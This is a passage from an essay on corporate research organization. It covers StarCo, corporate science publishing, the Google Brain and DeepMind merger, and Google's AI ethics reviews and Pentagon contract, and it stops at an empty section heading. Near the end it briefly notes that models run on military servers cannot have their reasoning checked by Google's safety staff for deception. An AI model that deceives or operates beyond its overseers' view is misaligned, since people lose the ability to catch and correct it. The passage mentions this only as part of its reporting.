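The two arrangements seemed to work best together. The link between subsidiaries' patents and market value was more than three times as strong in companies that had a corporate laboratory. Patents from inventors near a laboratory were associated with higher market value if a subsidiary owned them and slightly lower value if the parent did. If ownership does show who paid for the research, the most valuable arrangement was a laboratory doing research that a business had chosen. IBM's joint programs worked roughly this way.

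Both clues are imperfect, though. A pump engineer who lived ten miles from the laboratory would count as a laboratory inventor even if she had never been inside it. Companies also gain subsidiaries, and their patents, by buying other firms, and these purchases explained part of the link with market value. Some of the apparent benefit of divisional research may therefore come from good acquisitions.

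### A company that centralized its development

Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022), in *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation*, could see whether inventions reached products because they had the internal records of a large technology company, which they call StarCo. In the mid-2000s, StarCo moved most of its development work from the business units to a new central unit but left its central research laboratory unchanged. Hardly anyone moved offices, so the reorganization mainly changed who the engineers reported to.

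Yang and colleagues compared more than 12,000 inventions from the four years before and the four years after the change. About a third came from development groups that stayed in the business units. Relative to those groups, the centralized engineers' inventions became 7 to 14 percentage points less likely to end up in a product or an essential industry standard. This is a large drop, because only about 23 percent of the inventions compared were ever used. The drop was even larger for features customers could see, such as user interfaces. StarCo's head of research recalled "features that no product really at the end of the day used."

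StarCo had centralized partly to stop its business units from developing the same thing several times. Yang and colleagues measured duplication by how closely an invention's title resembled earlier titles. Duplication in the centralized groups fell by 9 to 19 percent of the average, relative to the groups that had not been centralized. In the raw figures, it barely changed in the centralized groups and rose in the others. StarCo's patent experts also became less likely to find that an earlier StarCo invention had anticipated a new one from the centralized groups.

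These results don't show that centralizing was a mistake. An invention counted as used whether it went into one product or ten, so the figures don't reflect how many products shared a component. Duplication can also be expensive. Yang and colleagues cite Thomas's 2011 analysis of the detergent market, which estimated that Procter & Gamble and Unilever could make more money with 20 and 30 percent fewer products, respectively.

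StarCo is only one company, and its managers did not choose at random which groups to centralize. They tended to centralize work on general technologies and leave product-specific work where it was. Yang and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar inventions, and still found a drop. The records also included data on use only for inventions that StarCo had tried to patent, which were fewer than a third of the total. StarCo replaced the whole structure after four years.

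### Scientists and managers on what went wrong

In 1996 and 1997, Roli Varma, a scholar of public administration, interviewed 72 scientists and 18 managers at six corporate laboratories, two each from the computer and office-machine, electronics and communications, and drug industries. *Research and Development (R&D) Management and Technical Expertise* (Varma, 2000) reports what the scientists and the managers each thought was holding research back.

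| Obstacle | Scientists who named it | Managers who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much emphasis on general management | 57 (79%) | 0 |
| Ineffective organizational structure | 48 (67%) | 2 (11%) |
| Move to business-oriented research | 43 (60%) | 4 (22%) |
| Too little long-term research | 40 (56%) | 11 (61%) |
| Inability to transfer research | 37 (51%) | 15 (83%) |
| Pressure from financial markets | 27 (38%) | 18 (100%) |
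| Too many meetings | 18 (25%) | 0 |

The inability to transfer research came second among the managers' complaints but only fifth among the scientists', possibly because the managers had to persuade the divisions to take the results. The scientists were more concerned about their own managers, who they said could put a price on a project but no longer understood it.

Both groups gave Varma similar reasons why transfer failed. The laboratory's work was often too advanced for the divisions to use. New technology could also mean replacing equipment before it had paid for itself, and division managers saw it as a disruption to an already demanding routine. Some scientists added that their own managers were bad at selling research.

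By then, divisions were paying for a growing share of the laboratories' research. As a result, scientists and division managers knew more about each other's work, but 15 of the 18 laboratory managers still named transfer as a problem. Giving the divisions control of the money had evidently not been enough to solve it. However, Varma did not interview anyone in the divisions, and they might have said the research itself was poor.

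### Why large companies publish less science

Large companies have also cut back on scientific research, judging by their publications. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015), in *Killing the Golden Goose?*, matched 1,014 American companies to about 312,000 scientific papers by their employees. In 1980 about 30 percent of the companies published at least one paper. By 2007 only about 10 percent did, while the share that obtained patents had risen from 20 to almost 30 percent. Some of this could reflect new companies entering the sample, but publications relative to R&D spending also fell within the same companies, by two-thirds of the average for the whole period.

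Investors also seemed to value research papers less over time. In 1980, a company with a 10 percent larger stock of publications was worth about 0.7 percent more than a similar company. By 2007, the difference was only 0.2 percent. For patents, the difference rose from about 0.7 to 1.8 percent over the same period. In the earlier half of nearly 30,000 acquisitions, buyers also paid more for firms that had published research, but in the later half they did not.

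The decline was in basic research, so greater secrecy doesn't seem to explain it. Secretive companies should have cut back most on applied papers, which are more likely to give something useful away. Science was also still useful to inventors, since patents cited scientific papers as often as before. In the later published version, *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) conclude that companies gained less from doing the research themselves.

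Arora and colleagues link the decline in corporate research to foreign competition and to companies' narrower range of businesses. A company that makes only pumps has fewer uses for a surprising discovery than one that also makes beds and scanners. Rivals' use of a company's research may also be part of the explanation. In their study of spillovers, they found that between 1980 and 2015, citations of a company's research grew faster in rivals' patents than in its own.

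Much of the science moved out of corporate laboratories. Fuqua School of Business' *The New Architecture of American Innovation* summarizes Arora and Belenzon's account of a system in which universities do most of the research, start-ups turn it into technology and large firms bring it to market. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, distinguishes a small group of leaders from companies that did research mainly to use other people's discoveries. Once universities and start-ups began to commercialize those discoveries, the second group had less need for laboratories, while some of the leaders continued to invest in basic science.

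A fall in publications does not necessarily mean researchers have less influence on products. General Electric's scientists, for example, got to know the businesses better even as they did less long-range work. The main series also ends in 2007, before Google and Facebook set up their AI laboratories, so it cannot show whether those laboratories reversed the trend.

### Companies choose their structure

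Companies often choose how to organize research for reasons that also affect their results. Suppose 100 companies work in fields full of promising problems and produce 20 important patents a year each, while another 100 work in quieter fields and produce 10 each. Both groups would produce the same number however they organized their research. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have a central laboratory, the companies with laboratories will average 18 important patents and those without will average 12. The laboratories have no effect in this example, but comparing the averages would suggest that they raise output by half.

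According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, the companies that took up research between the world wars tended to be large and already close to the technological frontier. So their novel patents and high market values may have come from the research, from the advantages they started with, or from both.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same company over time, as Argyres and colleagues did. But companies also choose when to reorganize. StarCo said in its annual report that it centralized partly because different technologies and markets were converging. If so, its engineers might have started sharing more technology even without a new structure. None of these studies assigned companies to a structure at random.

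Patents are also a poor measure of product decisions. Most of the inventions that StarCo tried to patent never reached a product or an essential standard, but a study based only on patents would have counted them all as successes.

The link between central research and broader patents is fairly well supported. It appears in comparisons between companies and within companies that changed their funding, and researchers measured central control in different ways. There is less evidence that inventions are more likely to reach a product when their developers report to a business unit, since the only direct measurement comes from StarCo. But that result is consistent with what researchers at GE and Kodak said about working more closely with the businesses.

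The studies offer much less evidence that one structure is better for the company overall. Arora, Belenzon and Rios found higher market values both in companies with corporate laboratories and in companies that left more research to their subsidiaries. A chief executive copying the most valuable companies in their sample would probably keep the laboratory and let the businesses choose some of its projects. But those companies may have been able to afford a laboratory because they were already doing well.

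## Google Brain and DeepMind: independence, merger and absorption

From 2014 to 2023, Google owned two large AI laboratories and organized them in nearly opposite ways. Google Brain belonged to Google Research in California and worked near the engineers who built the company's products. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and, as the journalist Nilay Patel described it, ran it as a separate company inside the same corporate parent. Because the laboratories worked in the same field for the same owner, they are easier to compare than laboratories at different companies. But DeepMind's founders had different aims from the start, so structure cannot explain everything that followed.

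### From the transformer to LaMDA

In 2017 a group of Google researchers, several of them at Google Brain, published a neural network design called the transformer. Earlier language models mostly processed a text one word at a time and tended to lose information from the beginning. A transformer compares the words in a passage directly, so it can connect the word "it" with a pump mentioned three sentences earlier. A computer can make many of these comparisons at once, which lets engineers train much larger models on many chips. Google let other researchers use the design freely, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

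Google was fairly quick to use transformers to improve its existing products. In 2019, for example, it began using one called BERT to interpret search queries. A chatbot was riskier because it would be a new product and might give people a reason not to search.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Google's chatbot Meena as a side project around 2018. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with an early GPT model. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

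Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project from Google Brain. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas then tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but executives would not approve a demonstration that the public could try. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, instead played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

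Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said the company changed its mind after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy. Google fired him and said his concerns had no merit.

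OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google declared a "code red" and in February 2023 announced its own chatbot, Bard, which used some of the LaMDA technology.

### Structure or caution about search

Google Brain had much of what PARC lacked when it tried to bring the Alto to market. Brain's researchers worked near the product teams, one of which tried out their chatbot, and the chief executive knew the project well enough to present it on stage. PARC's researchers had struggled to find anyone with the authority to approve their product. De Freitas and Shazeer reached the people who could approve theirs, but were turned down.

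In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who was working at Google at the time, says that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine search. The other half thought it was the future of search. Suleyman wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, so his account may be a little unfair to the skeptics.

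The concern that a chatbot would reduce search revenue made financial sense until another company launched one. Suppose a company earns $150 billion a year from search advertising, and a chatbot would bring in $4 billion a year but reduce search revenue by 3 percent, or $4.5 billion. The company would lose $0.5 billion a year by launching it, while a start-up with no search business would gain the full $4 billion. Once the start-up has launched its chatbot, the search company may lose the $4.5 billion whatever it does. In that case, it would gain from launching a chatbot that earned just $1 billion a year.

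Google held back a chatbot for years because it wasn't good enough. After ChatGPT came out, Google told reporters that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if Bard wasn't perfect. It also said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products.

Google probably had concerns besides money. It had refused even a limited release of Meena to outside researchers, which would hardly have threatened search revenue. Executives also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine in 2023, it soon had to limit the conversations because some of the replies were disturbing.

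Google's leaders have since given explanations. Pichai said that LaMDA "still had a lot of issues" and that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later (Fortune, 2025). Co-founder Sergey Brin is more critical. He says Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that it invested too little after the transformer paper (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*).

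Google's organizational structure may have contributed to the underinvestment, since Google Brain and DeepMind trained separate language models and Google had to divide its researchers and chips between them. But by 2021 Google had a chatbot that impressed many who tried it. Executives worried about safety, Google's reputation and its search business decided not to release it, and moving the laboratory probably would not have changed their minds.

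### DeepMind's plan for a board of nine

DeepMind's founders agreed to the sale partly because Google's money would let them concentrate on science. Google has never disclosed the price, but people familiar with the deal put it at about $650 million. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, said in a documentary ten years later that DeepMind could now "run independently, in London" and not work on products.

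One DeepMind group applied the lab's research to Google's business, making data centers more efficient and later helping Android phones save battery power. This work improved what Google already had but did not lead to new businesses. DeepMind was much better known for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It gave AlphaFold to scientists for free, and the work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

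DeepMind's independence also let it neglect projects that might have made money, which a laboratory that depended on contract funding could not have done. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on using AI for financial trading, and in simulations their system sometimes beat the market. Former employees said the problem was difficult and Hassabis was more interested in other things, and the project faded away.

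Google created a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone unit within it. Google's self-driving car project soon became one, named Waymo. According to people familiar with the talks, executives including Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, objected that AI was too important to the company. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many kinds of customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

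DeepMind's founders kept trying to gain independence. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees that they planned to break away. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. They also looked for outside money and discussed with Alphabet the terms on which it would continue to fund them. Alphabet refused, and the talks ended in 2021.

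A majority on the nine-member board would have been five votes, so DeepMind's three members would have needed two of the independents to win a vote, as would Alphabet's three. Alphabet could therefore have paid most of the laboratory's bills and still lost a vote on how to use its most important technology. A company could understandably refuse such an arrangement even if it trusted the board's members.

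People who worked on the plan said the founders thought a laboratory had to be free of Google's profit motive to develop AI responsibly. Others said Hassabis wanted control because he considered himself the best person to develop AI safely. The two motives are hard to tell apart because accounts of the talks depend heavily on people who took part in them. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as on critics such as Suleyman, who has fallen out with him. The proposed board would have suited either motive, although its independent members could have voted against Hassabis.

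### One owner and one customer

DeepMind's British accounts show more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024. All of it came from other Alphabet businesses, which paid to use DeepMind's technology. Over the same period, DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses.

Revenue of this kind is a poor measure of what the technology was worth. Suppose a pump company's laboratory charges the pump division $1 million a year for its sensor. If the head office raises the price to $2 million, the laboratory's accounts improve by $1 million and the division's worsen by the same amount, but the company is no richer. DeepMind's accounts likewise depended on prices agreed within one group of companies, so they cannot show whether it would have made a profit on its own.

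A laboratory with a single customer has a weak bargaining position. If DeepMind and Google could not agree on a price, DeepMind had no other buyer, while Google could turn to Google Brain for similar research. Bell Labs, by contrast, had captive customers at AT&T. DeepMind also lacked patents that competitors would pay for, which RCA Laboratories had.

The founders' main bargaining strength was that their researchers could leave. Several people from DeepMind had already joined OpenAI, and if many more had followed, Google would have owned a famous laboratory with few researchers left. Google therefore had a good reason to pay the researchers well and give them some freedom, but Alphabet still did not let the whole laboratory become independent.

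### A laboratory takes over a product

Pichai merged the laboratories in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind* that the Brain team would leave Google Research and join DeepMind in a new unit called Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Dean's first task was to help build a series of large models, later named Gemini.

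In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told employees that the new unit needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. A vice president of product joined his leadership team. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, led a new scientific board that oversaw research direction.

Over the next two years, Google gave the laboratory more of the work between research and the customer.

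| Date | Change | Reason Google gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain joined DeepMind | Faster progress and simpler decisions |
| April 2024 | The remaining teams building AI models in Google Research joined too | One place for work that needs the most computing power, and one contact for product teams |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team moved in from the search division | Better feedback and faster release of new models |
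| June 2025 | Kavukcuoglu also became Google's chief AI architect | Faster use of the models in products |

The April 2024 change, which Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future*, left Google Research with subjects such as quantum computing, algorithms and applied science, and moved some of the company's AI responsibility teams into Google DeepMind.

The October change was more unusual because Google moved a product team into the laboratory, whereas Kodak had moved its researchers into the business units. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, wrote that this would also help with post-training, the stage at which engineers adjust a finished model's behavior. Complaints from the app's users could now go straight to the people who trained the model. Hassabis no longer had to persuade a division to adopt his laboratory's work, but he became responsible for the app's deadlines.

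Hassabis may have wanted the extra responsibility. Earlier in 2024, Gemini had generated historically inaccurate pictures, including Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis demanded more control after this failure and got it. By then he ran a group of more than 6,000 people, according to Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*.

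Google also made it harder to publish research. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Dean announced new limits at a quarterly meeting in early 2023, and many employees reacted with cheerful emoji. "OpenAI was beating us at our own game," said one attendee. A former researcher recalled that getting a paper approved could take several intense reviews by senior staff.

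The new limits on publishing were a predictable response to OpenAI's success with the transformer, which Google had described in a public paper. Publishing less lets a company keep more of the benefit of its research without doing less of it. The disadvantage is that scientists like to publish, and Google had used its openness to recruit them.

In late 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed its rivals' models and led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. Fortune reports that Google put it into search faster than any earlier model. The merger probably helped, since Google no longer had two laboratories building competing models. But ChatGPT had also given Google's executives a strong reason to release products quickly, and they were spending far more on computing. In 2025 Google expected capital expenditures of about $75 billion. No one can say how well two separate laboratories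 would have done with the same money and urgency.

Some employees worried about the faster pace from the beginning. Fortune (2023) published a report that they thought Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

### Kavukcuoglu takes charge

When Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect in June 2025, he began reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He remained DeepMind's chief technology officer, still reporting to Hassabis in that role, and moved from London to California.

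On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and report only to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Hassabis became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and nobody succeeded him as DeepMind's chief executive. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

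Two people familiar with Demis Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). He had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu. The Information thought the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day.

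Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that the rest of the company was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." A report based on accounts from about a dozen people, summarized in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, also described control shifting to California and linked the shift to Brin's growing influence.

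Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained committed to London, where Hassabis and many other leaders would stay, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

Both accounts could be largely true. Hassabis may have been glad to go, and Kavukcuoglu, who has spent 13 years at DeepMind, may protect its research. But Hassabis founded DeepMind, had won a Nobel Prize and had long argued with Google for independence, while Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who works at headquarters and whose main task is to deliver Gemini. If Pichai wants something in six months that the researchers think will take two years, Kavukcuoglu is in a weaker position to refuse than Hassabis was.

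### What DeepMind gained and gave up

DeepMind's influence on Google's products has grown greatly, and the merged laboratory has a more direct route to customers than any laboratory at Xerox or RCA had. Before the merger, DeepMind had contributed to Google's data centers and phone batteries and supplied some other technology that Alphabet's businesses paid for. By August 2026, the merged laboratory's models were answering questions in Google search, and its own app had more than 950 million monthly users.

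The laboratory also took on Google's priorities, including some that turned out badly. One of Nolan's engineers said that in the summer of 2025 Google was so concerned with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat that it neglected Gemini's coding ability. Rivals moved ahead, and Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it. IBM's researchers had similarly worked closely with the mainframe divisions and shared their commitment to the wrong chips.

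Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models. Google was already training it when Kavukcuoglu took over, so the new leadership cannot take all the credit.

Employees also complained of exhaustion. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that some people at the company blamed low morale for part of Gemini's delay. In a single week in June 2026, Shazeer, who had returned to Google and was helping to lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and Jumper left for Anthropic. Google replied that people in the industry often change companies and pointed to researchers who were publicly excited about their work. Some of those who left also hoped to get rich from shares in companies about to go public, which would have tempted them whatever Google's structure.

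The loss of autonomy was clearest when employees objected to how Google used their work. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government work. Over 580 people at Google, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal. In May a group of London employees began trying to unionize. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service and said it would negotiate in good faith.

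DeepMind's founders had once proposed a board on which their three representatives and two independent members could have voted against such a contract. They might not have done so, since an independent DeepMind would still have needed money and chips, most likely from Google, and Alphabet could have made its support depend on the laboratory's cooperation. But employees could at least have tried to persuade someone other than Google's chief executive.

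AlphaFold is the best argument for DeepMind's earlier independence. No product division would have ordered it, and it has brought Alphabet little revenue, but it helped scientists around the world and led to Isomorphic Labs. Google DeepMind can still do such research, but those projects now have to compete with Gemini for people and computing power.

Dean left Google on the day of the August announcement to start a research company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. He said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which would be harder at a public company. Google is investing in Discovery Loop, as Xerox invested in Documentum, and will sell it computing services.

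## Google's ethics and responsibility teams: moved between research and policy

Since 2018 Google has placed the teams that judge its AI in a research laboratory, the policy department, and Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of its products. Some of these teams could refuse a project, while others could only advise or publish. In September 2026 Google moved about 90 people from Google DeepMind to the policy department, called global affairs, which also lobbies governments.

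### The Ethical AI group

Google Research had a group called Ethical AI, which studied problems such as bias in AI systems. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led it with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from text on the internet. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She named her conditions for staying, and in December Google ended her employment. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper had left out relevant work. The paper came out the following year.

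Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it. Google also had a reason to dislike the paper's conclusions, since it was already using a language model in search. Dean oversaw both the people who built such models and the people who criticized them, so the ethics group had nobody independent to appeal to in its reporting line.

In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes this as a move to stabilize the teams. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the group saw as an ally, resigned that April. A Google spokesman said that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI (*Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, BloombergQuint). According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021),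 the company made its review of research papers more consistent and appointed specialists to look at sensitive departures.

Ethical AI worked in the same organization as the people building language models, but it had no power to block products, and managers could prevent it from publishing papers. Its clearest influence came through the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how it performs on fairness tests. Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues had devised the format, and by 2022 Google's reviewers were regularly getting teams to publish model cards. There is no sign that the disputed paper changed a product.

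### Responsible Innovation and the committees

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google dropped it and published its AI Principles. These listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) credits the principles with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

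Jen Gennai set up the Responsible Innovation team the same year to apply the principles. Its staff included experts in ethics, human rights and user research, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Machine Learning Week's conference biography, *Jen Gennai*, places the team in global affairs.

Any team at Google could ask for a review, and reviewers also looked at new papers and product ideas as they came in. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes how they weighed benefits against harms, applied earlier decisions as precedents, and decided whether Google should go ahead. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reports that within six months of publishing the principles, Google had decided to hold off on selling general-purpose facial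 recognition.

The cloud division had its own committees. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google to build an AI system to help decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud thought credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but one of its committees, a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. The committee expected the system to repeat past discrimination because it would have learned from past lending. Claims Journal (2021) reports that Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and now told the sales team to refuse all such deals until researchers found better ways to deal with bias.

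The senior executives' council also held back new services that would read people's emotions. Google Cloud already sold a tool that sorted photographs of faces by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A second cloud committee blocked a plan to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment.

These committees had the power to veto launches and used it. They saw projects before Google had signed anything, and their members included managers whom the sales staff could not easily ignore. The head of sales for the credit deals wanted a general rule, perhaps because it would save his staff from pursuing customers whom the committee would refuse. Refusing was also easier because Google was giving up possible revenue rather than withdrawing a product that customers relied on. However, the examples come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had little reason to tell reporters about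 the arguments they had lost.

### Reviewing the first large models

In 2022 Google expanded its Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains that reviewers could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations, or ask for more extensive rework. They also had to consider the harm of not launching. The team did hundreds of reviews that year, and most projects could go ahead if they followed the reviewers' suggestions.

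The reviewers had more effect on Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They pointed out that it could produce fake photographs of real people, so Google blocked it from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the realistic ones, so Google relaxed the rule to allow pictures of people that did not look like photographs. Google still did not release Imagen that year, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin.

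The review changed Imagen's design and helped delay its release. Small businesses and other users wanted realistic pictures of people, so by the end of 2023 Google had agreed to offer them, with filters and strict testing. The warning about bias was sound, but it gave engineers no guidance on how far to correct the problem. In early 2024, Gemini overcorrected and produced inaccurate historical pictures.

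The chatbot LaMDA went through eleven reviews. The reviewers raised concerns about unfairness, false statements and people mistaking the program for a person. Google let outsiders try some limited applications of LaMDA in 2022. Executives had other reasons for holding it back, so it is hard to say how much the reviews delayed it.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) records more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, but does not show how thorough they were. Google found in testing that people might mistake Bard for a human in some situations, so it limited how the chatbot referred to itself. By then, a review was more likely to change how a chatbot behaved than to prevent its release.

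### Closer to the models

Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024. That April, Pichai told employees that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing.

DeepMind already had a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by DeepMind executives, which checked its research and projects against the AI Principles. The chairs could learn about a model earlier than a central reviewer could, but they were judging work that their own organization wanted to finish.

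By 2026 another DeepMind body, the Launch Review forum, was approving model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Presumably it can also veto them. Outsiders know much less about what the forum or the council has rejected than about Lemonaid, and neither body is publicly linked to a change as specific as the limits on Bard.

### The bans disappear

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from the AI Principles. *Responsible AI*, the post accompanying the revision, mentions that the company regularly reviews its policies and updates them as needed. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits of a project still had to substantially outweigh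 the risk of harm.

Hassabis was right that this test was old. The 2018 principles included much the same test, but they also contained the bans, so it was wrong to say that nothing had changed. Without a ban, it is no longer enough for a reviewer to show that a project is a weapon. She has to show that its harms are too large for its benefits, and a manager who wants the contract can usually think of more benefits.

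The old wording might not have stopped every military deal. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model like Gemini did not fit that description.

### What Turner tried

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a step meant to stop military contractors from using its models in their defense work. Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher, wanted Google to refuse too but had no say over contracts.

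Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but might care about a few people it could not replace. He focused on Dean, who helped lead Gemini and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The best evidence that the campaign had any effect is a New York Times report that the brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google.

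Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden the use of AI to pick out suspects from bulk data. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would have advised the chief scientist on contracts. It could have delayed a deal by up to ten days but not vetoed it. If managers overruled the body, Google would have had to tell its AI employees in a yearly report.

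Turner suggested that Dean lead this body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited about it but said an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff and offered to fly to London, but they stopped replying. Late one night at the end of April, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

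Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner, who resigned, considers the restriction unenforceable. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director also quit over the company's defense contracts.

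Google maintained that offering its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis no longer puts much faith in formal safeguards like the board he once sought for DeepMind. He told his biographer, Mallaby, that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and that earning trust had given him a place in discussions about safety. Turner replies that Hassabis had that place when Google negotiated the Pentagon deal, and the deal still had no binding limits, but concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

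This account comes only from Turner, who was disappointed by the people he describes. He leaves out the contents of private conversations and tells readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly. He also infers from the contract's weakness that Dean never threatened to resign. But Turner had warned managers for weeks that Google would sign, while they assured him it would not.

A formal review at Google did stop a military project that same winter. The company had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, and its proposal was among those that advanced. Google withdrew on February 11, officially because it lacked resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

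The reviewers knew what the drones were for. A contract for any lawful use gives them much less to judge, because the government can choose the uses after Google has signed. Turner believes the military runs Gemini on servers with no connection to Google. If so, Google's safety staff cannot read the model's reasoning to check for deception, as they can on Google's own systems.

### Ninety people go to global affairs

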